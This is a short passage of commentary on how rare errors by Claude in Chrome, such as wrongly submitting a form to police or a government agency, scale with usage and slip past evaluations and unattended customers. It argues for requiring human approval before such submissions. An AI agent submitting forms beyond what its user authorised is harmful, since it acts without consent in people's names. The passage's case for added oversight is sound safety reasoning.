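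The number of users also matters. If Claude wrongly submitted a form in one session out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 runs would probably not reveal it, but a product with a million sessions a day would have about ten such errors daily. Customers may notice some of these errors, since they are closer to the task than an evaluator reading transcripts weeks later, but they are less likely to if they have left Claude to work by itself.

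Anthropic can defend keeping its products online, but its reason for disconnecting the evaluations also applies to those products. If the company is not yet sure its monitoring reliably catches a wrongly submitted form, it could require a person's approval before Claude in Chrome submits anything to a police force or government agency. Most customers would rarely see the approval request, so they might read it when it appeared.
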